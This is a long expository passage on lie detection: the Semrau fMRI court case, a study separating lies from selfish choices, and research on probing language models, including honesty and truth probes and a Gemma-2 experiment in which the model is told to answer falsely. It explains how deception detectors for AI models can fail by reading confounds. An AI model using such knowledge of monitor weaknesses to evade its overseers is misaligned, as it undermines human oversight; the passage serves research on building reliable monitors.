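In 2008 a grand jury indicted Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies sent psychiatrists to nursing homes, for overcharging public health insurance programmes. Semrau blamed confusing billing codes and denied any intent to defraud. To support his denial, his lawyer contacted Steven Laken, the head of Cephos, who scanned Semrau's brain free of charge.

Before each question about the charges, Semrau saw an instruction to lie or to tell the truth. The first scan concerned the billing codes, and Laken concluded that Semrau was "not deceptive". The second, about charges for a test of involuntary movements, indicated deception. Laken thought tiredness might have affected this result, so he repeated the scan about two weeks later with shorter questions, and Semrau passed.

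Laken also discounted the failed scan on statistical grounds, reporting that when someone claims to be truthful, a "deceptive" result is correct only 6% of the time. Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified for the government, said this was mathematically wrong. The 6% was actually the share of honest people whom the test would clear at a score like Semrau's. If the test flags 94% of honest people and every liar, its Bayes factor is 1/0.94, or 1.06. A flag then raises the probability of lying from 50% to 52%, so the failed scan is nearly worthless as evidence, but it still doesn't suggest honesty.

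The trial court excluded the scans, and a jury convicted Semrau on three counts of fraud. In September 2012 an appeals court upheld the exclusion in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*. Judge Stranch (2012), writing for the court, gave two independent grounds. One was Rule 702 of the federal rules of evidence, which requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods, reliably applied. Nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory, and scientists did not generally accept it for real cases. Semrau was 63, while the people in Laken's studies were between 18 and 50. None of those studies had retested anyone who failed a scan, and the court worried that Laken's reasoning could justify repeating the test until a person passed. If a liar had a one in five chance of passing each scan, two independent attempts would raise the chance of passing at least once to 36%.

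The other ground was Rule 403, which lets a court exclude evidence when the risk of misleading a jury or causing unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the evidence's value. The prosecution had not known about the scans, and Semrau risked nothing by taking them because a bad result would have stayed private. Laken also conceded that he could judge only whether Semrau had been truthful overall. Semrau might have lied on some of the most important questions, and Laken could not say how many lies would change the result.

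Stranch also doubted whether anyone could measure the error rate for real lies. Only Semrau knew what he had intended, so there was nothing to check the scan against. The mock thefts avoided this problem because the researchers had arranged the lies, but that also made the lies unrealistic. The US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee had suggested that a court might one day admit such scans without a real-world error rate if further research led the scientific community to accept them.

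State courts in New York and Maryland also rejected fMRI lie detection evidence, in 2010 and 2012. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer had argued that excluding imperfect science can make verdicts worse, because jurors then rely on their own impressions. This concern is reasonable, since people spot liars barely better than chance. But it supports admitting a scan only if the scan is more reliable than the jurors, and there was no good evidence of this for real accusations.

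### Selfish choices with and without a lie

Reported accuracy in the laboratory remained high. In *Polygraphy and Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Lie Detection*, Langleben, Hakun and Seelig (2021) cite studies in which machine-learning classifiers detected deception with more than 90% accuracy, and note that this compares favourably with the polygraph. In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) investigated what such a classifier detects.

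They used a two-player game. The sender sees two ways to split some money, such as $10 for the sender and $7 for the receiver, or the reverse. The receiver chooses between them, knowing only what the sender's message says. In the deception game, the sender picks one of two messages, "Option A will earn you more money than B" or the opposite. In nearly every round, the false message favours the sender, so senders have a motive to lie, but nobody tells them to.

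The control game has the same players and amounts of money. The only difference is that the messages state a wish, such as "I prefer that you choose option A", so a sender can still be selfish without making a false claim about the money. The researchers told senders in both games that receivers follow the advice 78% of the time.

Forty people played both games in the scanner, and the analysis covered the 33 whose choices varied enough. They sent the selfish message 54.6% of the time when it was a lie and 61.9% of the time when it was only a preference. The difference suggests that having to lie deterred some people.

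Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on scans from the deception game, using 32 people at a time and testing on the one left out. Given two averaged scans from that person, one for lies and one for truths, the classifier told them apart for 26 of the 33 people (78.8%). For single choices, its AUROC was only 0.566. Averaging removes much of the noise, but an investigator cannot rely on it to judge one particular statement.

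They then applied the same classifier to the control game, which involved no lies. If it had detected lying, it should have scored at chance, but it told selfish choices from generous ones in 69.7% of people, and its AUROC for single choices was 0.554. Neither figure differed significantly from the corresponding score for lies. With only 33 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the classifier clearly responded to something the two games shared. It also could not tell lies in one game from selfish preferences in the other.

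Under this test, a detector must not give a positive result when the property is absent, even if everything that usually accompanies it is present. Held-out data cannot provide this safeguard. In the deception game, lying and selfishness went together in both the training and test data, so a detector of selfishness could pass as a detector of lies. Hakun and Gamer had used a similar comparison to question what activity in brain regions shows. Lee and colleagues applied it to a trained classifier, then tried to repair the classifier.

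### Dual-goal tuning

Their method, dual-goal tuning, looks for weights that predict lies in the deception game but perform at chance in the control game. Let X₁ hold the scans from the deception game, with one row per choice, and let y₁ record which choices were lies. X₂ and y₂ hold the scans and the selfish choices from the control game. With all values measured from their averages, the method minimises

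‖y₁ − X₁w‖² + λ‖w‖² + ω w·c, where c = X₂ᵀy₂

The first part is the error in predicting lies, and the second penalizes large weights. In the third part, c measures how strongly each voxel's activity rises with selfish choices in the control game, so w·c is large when the classifier gives selfish choices high scores. The researchers choose λ and ω to predict lies as well as possible while keeping performance in the control game at chance.

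Searching for both values at once takes a lot of computation. In practice, Lee and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier and then subtracted the part of its weights that pointed along c:

new w = w − ω (w·c / c·c) c

For example, suppose there are two voxels with ordinary weights (2, 1). An honest selfish choice raises each voxel by 1, while a selfish lie raises the first by 2 and the second by 1. The honest choice then raises the score by 3 and the lie raises it by 5, so both look suspicious. Here c points along (1, 1), and with ω = 1 the new weights are (2, 1) − 1.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5). The honest choice no longer changes the score, while the lie still raises it by 0.5. The correction removes most of the signal but keeps the part that distinguishes lies. If the lie had raised both voxels equally, the corrected score would not have detected it.

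With real data, ω usually has to be greater than 1. Noise makes the c measured in the training group differ somewhat from a new person's c, so subtracting the group's c once would leave some of the shared signal.

The table compares the two classifiers on single choices by people left out of the training.

| Test | Ordinary classifier | After dual-goal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Lies against truths (AUROC) | 0.566 | 0.560 |
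| Correlation with selfish choices in the control game | 0.084 | −0.007 |
| Lies against selfish preferences (AUROC) | Not above chance | 0.533 |

The correction therefore reduced accuracy very little. The last row is important because a correlation near zero could mean that the study was too small to detect a real one. Lee and colleagues compare the problem to a pregnancy test, which measures a hormone and works well in most people but can fail in patients with certain cancers that raise the same hormone. To show that a new test is better, researchers would have to try it on a group that includes both pregnant women and such patients. In this study, lies and selfish preferences corresponded to pregnancy and cancer, and only dual-goal tuning separated them.

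Three other corrections did worse. Leaving out the voxels most associated with selfishness also removed information about lies, because many voxels carried information about both. Another method statistically removed the variation in selfish choices from the record of lies, but it left a shared signal in the scans. The third added the control choices to the training data and labelled them all as truths. This can put selfish choices on the truthful side of the boundary, but they may still score higher for lying than generous ones, so moving the threshold would make the classifier confuse selfishness with lying again.

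### What the control game leaves out

Dual-goal tuning can remove only what the control game also involves, such as selfish motives, weighing the money, or guessing what the receiver will do. It cannot rule out processes that occur only when a message can be true or false. Senders in the deception game may have checked which message was true, suppressed an honest answer, or worried more about how they would look. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining signal could reflect such processes and may not be unique to deception.

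The brain maps give some reason to take this seriously. The correction removed the predictive signal from the left occipital pole, a visual area at the back of the brain, while part of the superior frontal gyrus kept it. But 64% of the voxels in a larger cluster in the left occipital cortex still predicted lies after the correction, by a lenient statistical standard. It is hard to see why a largely visual region would contain a signal of deception itself. The AUROC for lies also fell to 0.506 when the researchers measured activity from the moment the options appeared instead of from the button press.

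Even the corrected classifier is far from a practical lie detector, since it distinguished lies from selfish preferences with an AUROC of only 0.533. The senders chose freely whether to lie, but they could do so only by selecting a ready-made message, for small sums and with no risk of exposure.

Researchers could add control tasks, such as ones that demand as much memory or self-control as lying does. For a defendant like Semrau, the most relevant comparison would be with honest people of a similar age who face prison and are questioned about decisions they made years ago.

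## What a probe scores when nothing was learned, from 2018

The control game in the lie detection study checked whether a classifier still gave positive results when nobody was lying. AI researchers can run a more drastic check that is impossible with a brain. They can replace all of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones, then train a new probe on the resulting activations and measure how well it does.

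### Probing random networks

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, ran this check on sentence encoders, networks that turn a whole sentence into one list of numbers. They created ten tasks. In each, a probe trained on 100,000 sentences had to predict a property such as the tense of the main verb. One encoder had learned to translate English into French, and another had the same design but random weights. For comparison, they also averaged the vectors of the words in each sentence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the tasks.

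| Property | Chance | Average of word vectors | Random encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Singular or plural object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| Whether a word has been swapped | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

Training the network to translate added only 0.3 points to the probe's score for tense, so the final 89.5% is not, on its own, good evidence that a network learns about tense when it learns to translate. Most of the score came from the word vectors, which other software had already learned from a large body of text and which reflect tense and number. Also, in 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb had the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe could get it right from the other verbs.

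Random weights scramble this information but need not destroy it. Suppose that plural nouns have the vector (1, 0) and singular nouns (0, 1), and that a random layer turns (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 3b). The vectors become (2, 1) and (1, 3). A probe with the weights (0.8, −0.6) gives them scores of 1 and −1, so it separates them perfectly. More generally, if a layer multiplies its input x by an invertible matrix M, then

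w·x = (M⁻ᵀw)·(Mx)

and any linear probe that works before the layer has an equivalent after it. Real layers are not this simple and do lose some information.

The results for swapped words are harder to explain. In half of the sentences, Conneau and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with another, for example "ploy" with "spoonful". A probe on averaged word vectors detected the swaps little better than chance, but a probe on the random encoder did as well as one on the trained encoder. Something in the encoder's design must help, though they could not say what. In a smaller comparison, the probe on the random encoder labelled 83% of sentences as altered when only 52% were.

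Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, got a similar result for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. When the probe was trained on all the labelled data, their best trained networks beat random ones by only a few percentage points. The gap was larger with less labelled data, which suggests that the probe had learned much of the task by itself.

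### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They kept the sentences and the 45 part-of-speech tags, but gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "dog" was tagged as an adverb, it had that tag wherever it appeared. English grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

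A control task differs from the label shuffling that brain imaging researchers use. If every occurrence of a word gets its own random label, nothing learned in training helps with held-out data, and even a very powerful probe scores at chance. In a control task, a word keeps its random tag in every sentence, so a probe that memorised the tag in training is still correct on new sentences. The score therefore shows how accurate the probe can be through memorisation alone.

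Hewitt and Liang subtracted the accuracy on the control task from the accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity. (Poldrack's measure of a brain region's selectivity is something else.) They tested several probes on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
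| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on real tags, but it was far better at memorising. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a similar probe scored 92.3% with the real structure and 93.0% with an arbitrary one. The 92.3% is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Randomly switching off some of a probe's inputs and units during training, the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably help.

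Control tasks can also change how layers compare. Probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but the gap between accuracy on real tags and on random tags was larger for the second layer (31.4 points) than for the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer and that the probe was using them as a shortcut, so higher accuracy does not necessarily mean that a layer represents parts of speech better. Probes on a random network reached 96.3% on real tags, almost matching the second layer, but the gap was only 20.6 points.

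### What control tasks do not control

A control task measures a probe's capacity to memorise, but it does not rule out confounds. Suppose an honesty probe responds only to the word "deceptive" in the prompt. That word doesn't help predict arbitrary labels, so the probe would do well on the real task and badly on the control task, giving it high selectivity. Barez and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that high selectivity indicates that the activations "genuinely" encode the property.

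Researchers can sometimes design a control for a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. A probe could do well just by detecting the position, because success is more common at some positions than at others. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes still score higher than these controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so position alone cannot explain their scores.

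Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the whole approach. They saw no reason to punish a probe for memorising, since knowing a language involves a good deal of memorisation. They also questioned what probes can tell us about a network at all. Let S be a sentence, R the activations it produces and T the grammatical labels. Processing cannot add information about the labels, so

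I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If every sentence produces different activations, then someone could in principle recover the sentence from them, and the two sides are equal. A perfect probe would therefore tell us how much a sentence reveals about its grammar, and nothing about the network.

A network can change how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues urged researchers to define this ease properly, but did not do so themselves. They measured how much BERT, a language model from 2018, improved on fixed word vectors. In English, a word's part of speech starts with 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Fixed vectors reduced this to 0.39 bits and BERT to 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. The part of speech of most words can be identified without context,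 so this is a poor test of what BERT has learned about sentences.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a further problem with control tasks. Probes' scores on the arbitrary tags fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained network with a random one. If only the probe can learn the tags, its score should not depend on the network. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the random network had instead made the tags easier to memorise. In both cases, the control score partly reflects how easily a probe can recognise words from the activations. A linear probe's 26 points of selectivity on ELMo therefore depend on the network as well as the probe, which makes selectivity difficult to compare across networks.

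### Lessons from neuroscience

In 2021, Hewitt and two MIT researchers, Anna Ivanova and Noga Zaslavsky, asked what researchers arguing over probes could learn from brain research. They concluded that no single probe is best, because researchers use probes for different purposes. They recommended that researchers state their purpose and then choose the probe's direction and expressive power to suit it.

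Prediction can run in either direction between activations and properties. Nearly all probes of artificial networks are decoders, which predict a property from the activations. An encoder does the reverse, predicting the activations from a list of properties. A decoder can succeed even if the property accounts for a tiny part of a layer's activity, because the decoder ignores the rest. An encoder measures how large that part is. If the sounds of words predict a layer's activations better than their grammar does, the layer probably has more to do with sound than with grammar, even though a decoder may recover both.

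A probe's expressive power is how complicated a relationship it can learn. If each stage of a system receives input only from the stage before, a powerful enough probe can extract from an early stage anything that is available later. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", because a powerful decoder could recognise objects even from the eye's signals. An unrestricted probe therefore cannot show where in a network a computation takes place.

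| Purpose | Suitable probe |
|---|---|
| Find out whether a property is predictable at all | Decoder, as powerful as possible |
| Compare two descriptions of what a layer represents | Encoder |
| Find activations to change in an experiment | Encoder or decoder |
| Find out whether later layers could easily use a property | Decoder that imitates how those layers read it |
| Discover how the network arranges a property | Either, with a simple form such as a straight line |

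Many researchers use linear probes to find what information later layers could use. Ivanova and colleagues doubt that linear probes are always right for this, since most steps between layers are nonlinear. A linear probe may miss information that the next layer can use. If a probe only has to predict lies, there is no reason to prefer a weak one.

### Film reviews and an untrained BERT

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) raised the problem again in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They gave a BERT with random weights 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. A simple probe on these averages could predict better than chance whether unseen sentences were positive or negative. They compared this to the dead salmon whose brain had seemed to respond to photographs, and listed similar results for several other methods of explaining networks.

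They proposed a test in which the trained network has to beat random copies of itself. Researchers give the same design B different sets of random weights, train a probe on each and count how many score at least as well as the probe on the trained network. If the count is k, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks. If none matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or 0.048, but if one does, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. The trained network therefore has to beat all 20 to pass at the usual 5% level.

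The sentiment experiment used 1,000 sentences. Probes on the trained BERT easily beat guessing at every layer, but no layer passed the new test. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. A third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the coordinates of places from their names. This time the random copies kept the trained model's word vectors, which already contained some geography. The trained model's last layers still clearly beat the random copies.

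The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. With only 20 random copies, a single one that scores well by chance is enough to make a layer fail the test, and BERT's advantage over the copies grew in the later layers. What the test shows also depends on which weights researchers randomise. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference, while randomising all but the word vectors tests whether the layers above them added anything. The same issue arose with Rubinov's null models of brain networks, because a comparison can only rule out the explanations it includes. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that rejecting a null hypothesis does not establish that a network represents a property in the proposed way.

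### How far the salmon comparison holds

The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs. Its active voxels were noise and would probably have been in different places in a second scan. But a BERT with random weights receives the text of the review, and its output preserves much of that information. Each word starts with an arbitrary vector, but it is the same vector every time, so the average over a sentence partly reflects which words the sentence contains. From labelled examples, a probe can learn which patterns go with "awful" and which with "wonderful". The probe also works on new reviews, and would improve with more data.

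This result would survive testing on held-out data and correction for multiple tests, because the random network's activations really do contain information about sentiment. A good probe score therefore does not by itself show that training taught a network to represent sentiment. Méloux and colleagues call such findings false discoveries, which is accurate only when the finding is a claim about what the network learned, not about what information its activations contain. The result is closer to decoding from the retina, where the information is also real, than to the salmon, where the signal was a statistical accident.

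Likewise, if honest and deceptive prompts contain different words, an honesty probe may well separate them in a network with random weights.

### Several explanations for the same data

Méloux and colleagues consider their test "a very low bar" and think the underlying problem is non-identifiability. A question is identifiable if the possible observations would be enough to single out one answer. In a statistical model with parameters θ, this means that different values of θ always predict different distributions of data:

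θ ≠ θ′ implies P(data | θ) ≠ P(data | θ′)

Probes often don't meet this condition. Suppose that in every training example, honest answers have the activations (0, 0) and deceptive ones have (1, 1). A probe that uses only the first activation classifies every example correctly, and so does one that uses only the second. If a new answer has the activations (1, 0), the first probe labels it deceptive and the second labels it honest. More training examples of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

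Experiments that change activations can have a related problem. If either of two pathways in a network can produce an answer on its own, two researchers may explain the behaviour by different pathways, and both explanations will fit. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers specify which questions an explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, and that they report how uncertain it is. This would expose many disagreements, though they admit that their framework is tentative and that identifiability is so far only an analogy in this field.

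Non-identifiability explains why two good probes can disagree on new data, but it is a less convincing explanation of the film review result. Whether a probe can predict sentiment from a BERT with random weights is a well-defined question, and the answer is yes. The mistake is using that answer to draw conclusions about what BERT learned.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a scale that separates what a probe could get from the input anyway from what the network adds. The floor is the best score that a predictor can reach from simple features of the input, such as short sequences of letters, without using the network. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the probe's result becomes

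share of headroom = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One of Garg's examples is a well-known study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who predicted the coordinates of places around the world from the activations of Meta's language model Llama-2. Their probe on the largest version had an R² of 0.91. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) Place names alone gave an R² of 0.61, since spelling is a clue to where a place is. The probe's share of the remaining headroom is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77, so it explained most of the variation that the names did not.

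The same calculation gives very different results for other published probes:

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide (R²) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

For New York, borough names and street numbers could explain nearly the whole score. The last row comes from Marks and Tegmark. Wording alone predicted with 97% to 99% accuracy whether statements comparing two numbers were true, so a probe trained and tested on those statements could show little. But a text classifier trained on the number comparisons was useless for judging whether a Spanish word had been translated correctly, while a probe trained on them still worked. That is much better evidence that the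 model's activations carry information about truth beyond the wording.

In another case, probes identified attributes of a chatbot's users, such as age and education, with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that saw only the text was 92% to 98% accurate. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the scores neither support nor rule out the claim that the model represents them.

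The ceiling matters when the data change. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies and then tested them on noisier studies. A probe's R² for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's score covered 0.63/0.81 = 0.78 of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 0.31/0.38 = 0.82 after it. R² fell because the input had become less informative, and the networks were still extracting about the same share of the available information.

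For most published probes of language models, nobody can calculate the true ceiling. Garg sets it to 1, which makes the share of headroom too low if the real ceiling is lower. The floor can make the share too high, because a better text classifier might raise the floor and shrink the network's apparent contribution. Garg therefore advises researchers to choose the simple features before they see the probe's score, and to report several floors if there is no obvious choice. The scale also suits artificial networks better than brains. A network's activations normally depend only on its input and weights, so no probe can truly beat the ceiling, whereas a brain's activity also depends on memories, moods and bodily signals that the experimenter never measured.

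## Whether a network uses what a probe reads, from 2020

A probe that outperforms both a random-network baseline and a good text classifier shows only that a property is decodable. Brain imaging researchers who followed the decoder's dictum had few ways to check that the brain used what they decoded, but AI researchers can change a network's activations while it runs and see whether its behaviour changes.

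### Experimental access in brains and networks

Chris Olah, who studies the insides of artificial networks, listed the advantages over brain research in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, made a similar comparison. The main differences are these:

| | Human brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
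| Recording | Small samples of neurons, or indirect signals such as blood oxygen | Every unit, for any number of inputs, without recording noise |
| Repeating a trial | Neurons can respond differently to the same input | The same units, unchanged, with as little randomness as the researcher wants |
| Connections | Map incomplete, strengths unknown | Every weight on file |
| Changing activity | Natural damage, magnetic stimulation | Any unit set to any value |
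| Sharing | Every brain is different | Every laboratory can study an exact copy |

Some of these advantages are very large. Olah estimates that the human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early visual layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, have about 1,000 distinct ones. Researchers can therefore study every neuron in those layers. Researchers elsewhere can also examine the same neuron years later, whereas neuroscientists usually lose access to a neuron soon after they find it.

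Brain researchers also intervene on the systems they study. He and colleagues cite a study in which brain stimulation influenced how often people chose to deceive. They also describe a more informative experiment, which replaces the representation of one input with the representation of another. This is usually impossible in a brain but common in networks. For AI, the main restriction is legal and commercial, because outsiders who can reach a model only through a company's interface usually cannot see or change its activations.

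### Properties that the task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked whether probes can find properties that a network has no reason to use. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence's main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose between the three answers. Another network learned from an equally large sample with mixed tenses. The researchers then trained probes to tell the tense of new sentences from each network's activations. They repeated the experiment with whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

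The table gives the probes' accuracy for one of the network designs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Network trained on varied sentences | Network trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

As in the experiments by Conneau and colleagues, much of this information came from the word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the two networks' scores for tense fell to 63.8% and 63.1%, still about equal.

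They also built an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the correct answer. A probe still detected whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance, though it was less accurate on smaller networks, which may have less room for irrelevant information.

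Ravichander and colleagues concluded that networks encode some properties incidentally, so a probe cannot show which information a network relies on. Their experiments show only that the networks did not need these properties. An unneeded property can still influence a network's answers, and researchers have to change the activations to find out whether it does.

### Removing a property from BERT

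Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by deleting a property from the activations and measuring how much worse the network became at its own task. To delete whatever a linear probe with weights w detects, they subtract the part of the activation vector h that points along w:

new h = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The toy honesty probe had w = (2, 1), so w·w = 5. For the statement about the blue whale, the honest activations were (1, 2) and the deceptive ones were (3, 3), so w·h is 4 and 9, respectively. Subtracting 4/5 × (2, 1) from the honest vector and 9/5 × (2, 1) from the deceptive one turns both into (−0.6, 1.2), so no classifier can tell them apart.

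One step is enough here because every training pair differs by exactly (2, 1). In a real network a property usually affects many directions, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on the altered activations, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

They applied this to BERT just before it chooses a word. With the whole sentence visible, BERT reproduced the right word 94% of the time. The table shows what happened when they deleted each property or the same number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

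| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Correct words after deletion | Correct words after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
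| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find phrase boundaries with more than 83% accuracy, yet deleting this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the end. Deleting part-of-speech information, however, hurt performance far more than deleting random directions did, which is good evidence that the final step depends on parts of speech or on something closely tied to them.

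The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. BERT has 768 activations per token at this point, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30, and deleting random directions was nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output step. This fully or nearly restored its accuracy for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%, so the deletion had evidently destroyed other information as well. When the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT, as it is in training, accuracy fell to 4.7% with either kind of deletion. They still count grammatical relations among the properties that matter for predicting words, but these figures hardly support that.

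They also found no significant correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much BERT's performance dropped when that property was removed. But with only six properties, the test could have detected only a very strong correlation.

### Counting squares and rectangles

A network can also use information that a probe decodes poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in simple images. This kind of network divides an image into patches, gives each patch a token, and produces its answer from one extra token, called CLS. After training, the network counted up to ten objects without a mistake.

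Huang and Chang used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another and lets the second run continue. In one experiment, the first image contained a square and a rectangle, and the network's answer was two. The second contained only the square, in the same place, and the answer was one. If the square's token described only the square, copying its activations from the first run into the second should have changed nothing. But when Huang and Chang copied them in the middle layers, the answer changed from one to two, so the token must have carried information about the rest of the first image.

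Linear probes recovered the count poorly from object tokens in those layers. In the final layers they recovered it with more than 90% accuracy, but by then copying these tokens no longer affected the answer. Probes could read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only near the end of the network.

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers, the network is still moving information from the object tokens to CLS, so it soon overwrites whatever the researchers copied there. By the final layers, they suggest, CLS has received the necessary information, and the count remaining in the object tokens is no longer used. If they are right, the early copy of the count in CLS had no effect because the network overwrote it, so the lack of effect doesn't show that the count there normally goes unused.

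The evidence comes from one small network and 20 pairs of images. Each probe had only about 750 training examples for 768 activations, so some of the low scores may reflect a lack of data. The middle-layer tokens also did not hold an exact count. When an image had lost two of its three objects, copying the remaining object's tokens from the original run raised the answer from one to two, but never to three. Even so, the mismatch matters for honesty probes, because researchers usually choose the layer with the best score, and the information in that layer may no longer affect the answer.

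### A truth probe in Gemma-2

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe more relevant to honesty. They gave Google's language model Gemma-2-9B factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded its activations at layer 20 just before it answered "True" or "False". The probe, designed by Bürger and colleagues, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

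To see what the probe relied on, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, from a large collection:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active it is. The probe's score is then approximately

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

so w·dᵢ is the weight that the probe gives to feature i. Tiwari and colleagues ranked all 16,384 features by the size of this weight. They also ranked them by how much a slight change in each feature would shift Gemma-2's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but it means that most of what the probe weighted heavily was not what the output was most sensitive to. The overlap was between 11% and 14% whether they compared the top 16 features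 or the top 200.

They then subtracted sets of features from the activations, let the model continue, and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that appeared on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score much more than removing the shared ones did. Gemma-2 still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not simply broken the model.

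The researchers calculated these figures on the same statements they used to rank the features, which risks double dipping. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers, the probe-only features 8.5% and the random ones 1%. The order was the same, but the shared features led the probe-only ones by only 3.7 points.

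Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of the answers, so the experiment does not show that the direction was irrelevant. The problem was judging the features by the probe's weights alone. A feature can have a large weight but rarely be active, in which case removing it has almost no effect. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by both weight and activity, removing them flipped 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 features with the largest weights. Haufe and colleagues warned brain researchers about much the same mistake in 2013, when they explained that a classifier's weights do not show where a signal is.

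### Why the flips did not restore honesty

Gemma-2 had been told to lie, but removing the right features might make it tell the truth. The table shows the results for 800 answers after the researchers removed 16 shared features.

| Answer before | Answer after | Number |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | 86 |
| False | True | 4 |
| True | True | 624 |
| False | False | 86 |

The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. This implies that about 74 of the 90 flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and about 16 did the reverse.

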